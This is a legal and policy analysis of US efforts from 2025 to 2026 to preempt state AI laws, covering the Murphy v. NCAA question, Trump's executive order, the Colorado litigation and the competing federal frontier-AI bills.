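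The expert consensus on GE food does not settle whether Vermont's law was flawed, because that consensus concerned health, which was only one of the state's reasons for the label. A state law might also set a national standard without being copied. General Mills and other companies put Vermont's label on packages nationwide when no other state required one, and an AI developer might likewise follow Colorado's rules everywhere instead of maintaining a separate product for one state. Fu and Phillips-Robins tested whether Colorado's law might become the national standard by asking whether other states had copied it, which would not detect this effect.

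Congress also acted more slowly than their account suggests. It preempted Act 120 on its third attempt, more than two years after the governor signed the law.

### Has Congress preempted state law without replacing it?

Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that Congress "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement". Frazier and Thierer had already offered counterexamples, including the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). Like section 43201(c), it opens with the words "No State or political subdivision thereof may". The Act stopped states from taxing internet access and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online sales, and Congress did not create a federal tax instead.

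This is an exception, but a much smaller one than the AI moratorium would have been. According to a 2016 Congressional Research Service report on the Act, the original ban lasted three years and let 13 states that already taxed internet access continue. Section 43201(c) would have lasted ten years and suspended existing laws as well as new ones. The kind of loss would also have been different, since blocking a state law against biased hiring software reduces protection for job applicants rather than state revenue.

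The tax ban is also a warning about temporary measures. Congress extended it eight times and made it permanent in 2016.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a closer match. Congress lifted federal controls on airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes or services, so that states could not undo the deregulation. Airlines still had to follow federal safety rules. The claim therefore accurately describes what Congress usually does. In these exceptions, Congress wanted to keep a market largely free of regulation, as Frazier and Thierer did for AI.

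### Does the Constitution require a replacement?

Fu and Phillips-Robins also made the stronger claim that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. They relied on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a Supreme Court case about sports betting. An article in Just Security similarly called a ban without federal regulation "likely unconstitutional".

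The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to do. The Court applied the anticommandeering rule, which says that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. It rejected the argument that the statute was ordinary preemption, because a valid preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private actors rather than states. The ban on authorising betting did not regulate private actors, since it neither gave anyone a federal right to run a betting business nor prohibited anyone from running one.

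Section 43201(c) was also phrased as an order to the states. But the Court said in the same opinion that phrasing does not determine whether a provision is valid preemption. Its example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which provides that no state shall "enact or enforce any law" relating to airline rates, routes or services. The Court considered this valid preemption because it gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal constraints.

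Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, argues from this passage that an AI moratorium would be constitutional, though unwise without federal rules. Congress can preempt state law by granting a right as well as by imposing a duty, and it can grant a right without creating a regulatory scheme. It could therefore give companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws. Riggs adds that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause on the ground that the accompanying federal scheme was too limited.

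The betting statute in *Murphy* could not be redescribed as a private right in this way, because it stopped states from lifting a restriction and so made private people less free. The AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing restrictions. Treating the moratorium as a private right would therefore still leave *Murphy* to apply to laws like the betting statute.

There is still some doubt about how much federal law must accompany the right. The Court mentioned the federal constraints on airlines, whereas section 43201(c) came with no federal rules for AI companies. Some scholars believe that *Murphy* would invalidate even the internet tax ban, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*. No court has ruled on the AI moratorium, because it never became law. Based on the opinion's text, though, Riggs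 has the better argument, and Fu and Phillips-Robins claimed more than the Court held. The Senate version was less like a direct order, since a state could have kept enforcing its laws by giving up the broadband money.

### The defence bill

In November 2025 supporters tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress regards as essential to pass. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort. They wanted to head off new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump supported them in a social media post calling for a federal standard, which the summer's proposal had lacked. He wanted "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails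 to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025).

State lawmakers of both parties, parents, unions and faith leaders campaigned against the measure, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but that Republican leaders were looking at other places, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*. The final text left preemption out, and the Senate approved the bill on 17 December.

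The White House had meanwhile been preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order that circulated in November would have withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. The draft resembled Cruz's June proposal but would not need a Senate vote. Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December.

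## The executive order and the AI bills of 2026

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill. The order directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal statute that would override them, but it did not itself cancel any state law. In 2026 members of both parties in Congress drafted federal rules for the most capable AI models and paired them with preemption. By late November two groups of sponsors had switched to a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed.

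### What the order could and could not do

In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and repeated the patchwork argument. The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's. Trump claimed that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false results.

The executive order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. The order also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

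The order directed two White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state laws that conflicted with its policy. Their proposal had to leave states free to legislate on child safety, most data centre matters, and how state governments buy and use AI. These limits applied only to the proposal, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

An executive order cannot preempt state law the way a statute can. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, while an order instructs federal officials, whose powers come from the Constitution or Congress. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself displaced state law. Under the order, a state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it. The order's text lets the task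 force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy, whether or not the law is on the list. It does not require the Commerce Department to refer the law first, although JD Supra says it does.

Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation if Congress has given them the authority. Trump therefore told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its existing ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. Opponents could challenge either step in court on the ground that Congress never gave the agency that power over AI.

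### What the order produced

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The White House published its legislative framework in March.

The first court case was over Colorado's law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April to block it before it took effect on 30 June, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The federal government asked to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the government's first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down.

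Rather than relying on preemption, the Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause because it requires companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A win on that ground would do little to threaten state laws on other subjects, such as catastrophic risk. The extent of the task force's role in the case is also unclear, and the department did not answer when Axios asked about it (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

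### The state laws at stake

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. The laws apply mainly to large frontier developers, which are high-revenue companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

California's law requires large developers to publish plans for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these as events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, such as someone using a model to design a biological weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

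The other two laws follow the same pattern but differ in detail, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

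These differences are small enough that a company could probably satisfy all three states by following the strictest version of each rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states had passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while more demanding bills had failed. The patchwork argument is therefore weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws as a whole, although more states could add their own versions.

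Colorado's anti-discrimination law, SB24-205, applies to companies that develop AI and to those that use it for decisions such as hiring and lending. When the federal government joined xAI's case, efforts to amend and postpone the law were also under way.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Two more members from each party backed it. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have created federal duties for AI companies.

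The draft applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework covering how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. It would also have needed an audit by a federally licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Developers would have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers.

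In return, section 121 would have barred states from making, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. It exempted general laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after a model is released.

The audit requirement would also have expired after three years. The first audits were not due until a year after enactment, so they could have run for only about two of the three years of preemption.

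### Whether the draft displaced the state frontier laws

Accounts of the draft's effect on state laws conflicted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override state laws including Illinois's SB 315. A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

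The text supports the second account. The operative words of section 121 ban state laws, although its heading uses the word "Federalization". The section's definition of "development" includes training a model, evaluating it before release and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The state frontier laws govern these activities when they require companies to set risk thresholds and test models against them.

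A state could have argued that a duty to publish a safety plan regulates disclosure rather than development. The sponsors evidently read the section more broadly, because the same document listed California's AB 2013 as preempted, even though that law only requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Some duties, such as reporting an incident involving a model already in use, might have survived under the exemption for released models. But the core of all three laws would have been unenforceable for three years.

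Colorado's law would have been harder to classify. Its rules for employers and lenders that use AI concern released systems and would probably have remained in force. Its rules for developers might have been preempted if complying with them meant testing or changing a model before release. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that many state laws mix development and deployment in this way, so courts would have had to separate the two.

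### Reactions to the draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". He objected that existing state laws would become a federal ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new harms. The consumer group Public Knowledge objected that the draft would stop states from passing even light transparency and testing rules. The industry group NetChoice broadly supported the effort but thought the audits were too aggressive and put trade secrets at risk.

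The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took a middle position, calling the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far but saying that Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors' next version narrowed the preemption and strengthened the federal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July, a date given in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill kept the computing threshold and sorted frontier developers into tiers by how much they earn and spend.

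A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures were adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules.

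The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the June draft lacked. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

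Section 9 preempts state requirements on three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children from AI harms, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own governments' AI. Most of Colorado's law would not be preempted, because discrimination in hiring and lending is not one of the three subjects.

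The change helped the state frontier laws much less. Those laws mostly require disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The June draft would have suspended these duties for three years, whereas section 9 would preempt them indefinitely. State whistleblower protections would probably survive because they are not among the preempted subjects.

Section 9 bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that the word "new" exempts duties already in force. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Trahan's office said that the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. California's reading fits poorly with that purpose, because the standard would not be uniform if states could keep their existing laws.

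### Public Knowledge's support and the remaining objections

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for managing the risks of frontier models. Trahan's office publicised the endorsement in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. It said the sponsors had rewritten the bill over seven weeks and had addressed the group's central concern by limiting preemption to risks that the federal framework covers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research group, also welcomed the narrower preemption and the strong audit rules but asked for further improvements.

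The revision only partly addressed Public Knowledge's objection. States would again be free to regulate most AI issues, but they still could not pass a light transparency rule on catastrophic risk.

ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that preemption would start at once, while the market for licensed safety assessors would take years to develop. The bill's text supports the concern about timing. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a framework or undergo a compliance audit. Until then, a company might have neither a state nor a federal duty, as happened with food labels after July 2016.

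Carson also feared that courts would apply the preemption beyond catastrophic risk, to state laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording on incident reporting gives this fear some support, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that the incident be catastrophic or the model a frontier one. A state law requiring makers of medical AI to report malfunctions could fall within that wording, unless a court relied on the section's heading, which refers to frontier AI.

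The bill also protects more developers than it regulates. The federal duties apply to frontier developers, and the heaviest apply only to the largest of them, while Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. A company below the computing threshold would owe none of the Act's duties, yet no state could require it to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary could not close this gap by lowering the threshold, because the bill only allows raising it. This could matter if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

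ARI also objected that the bill had dropped the whistleblower protections and let developers decide for themselves, subject to the government's emergency power, whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the bill creates the office of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, although almost all the detailed rules depend on that official.

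LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred the bill to two committees. In September, the bill was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The Senate draft of September

Senators including Ted Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Reuters reported its terms on 11 September, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms.

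The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power would go or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

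The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether it would override only the state frontier laws or Colorado's as well. Even so, the outline was a marked change for Cruz, whose 2025 moratorium included no new federal duties for AI companies.

### The turn to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would make its rules a federal floor, leaving states free to set stricter ones. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

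The SAFE AI Act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, with civil penalties for violations. It would also let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text.

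A federal floor would address the complaint that Congress was weakening state protections, and it would avoid a gap in protection while federal agencies wrote their rules. But it would not give companies the single national standard that Obernolte and Trahan had promised in July.

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A new bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump's order of December 2025 called for a federal law that forbids conflicting state rules.
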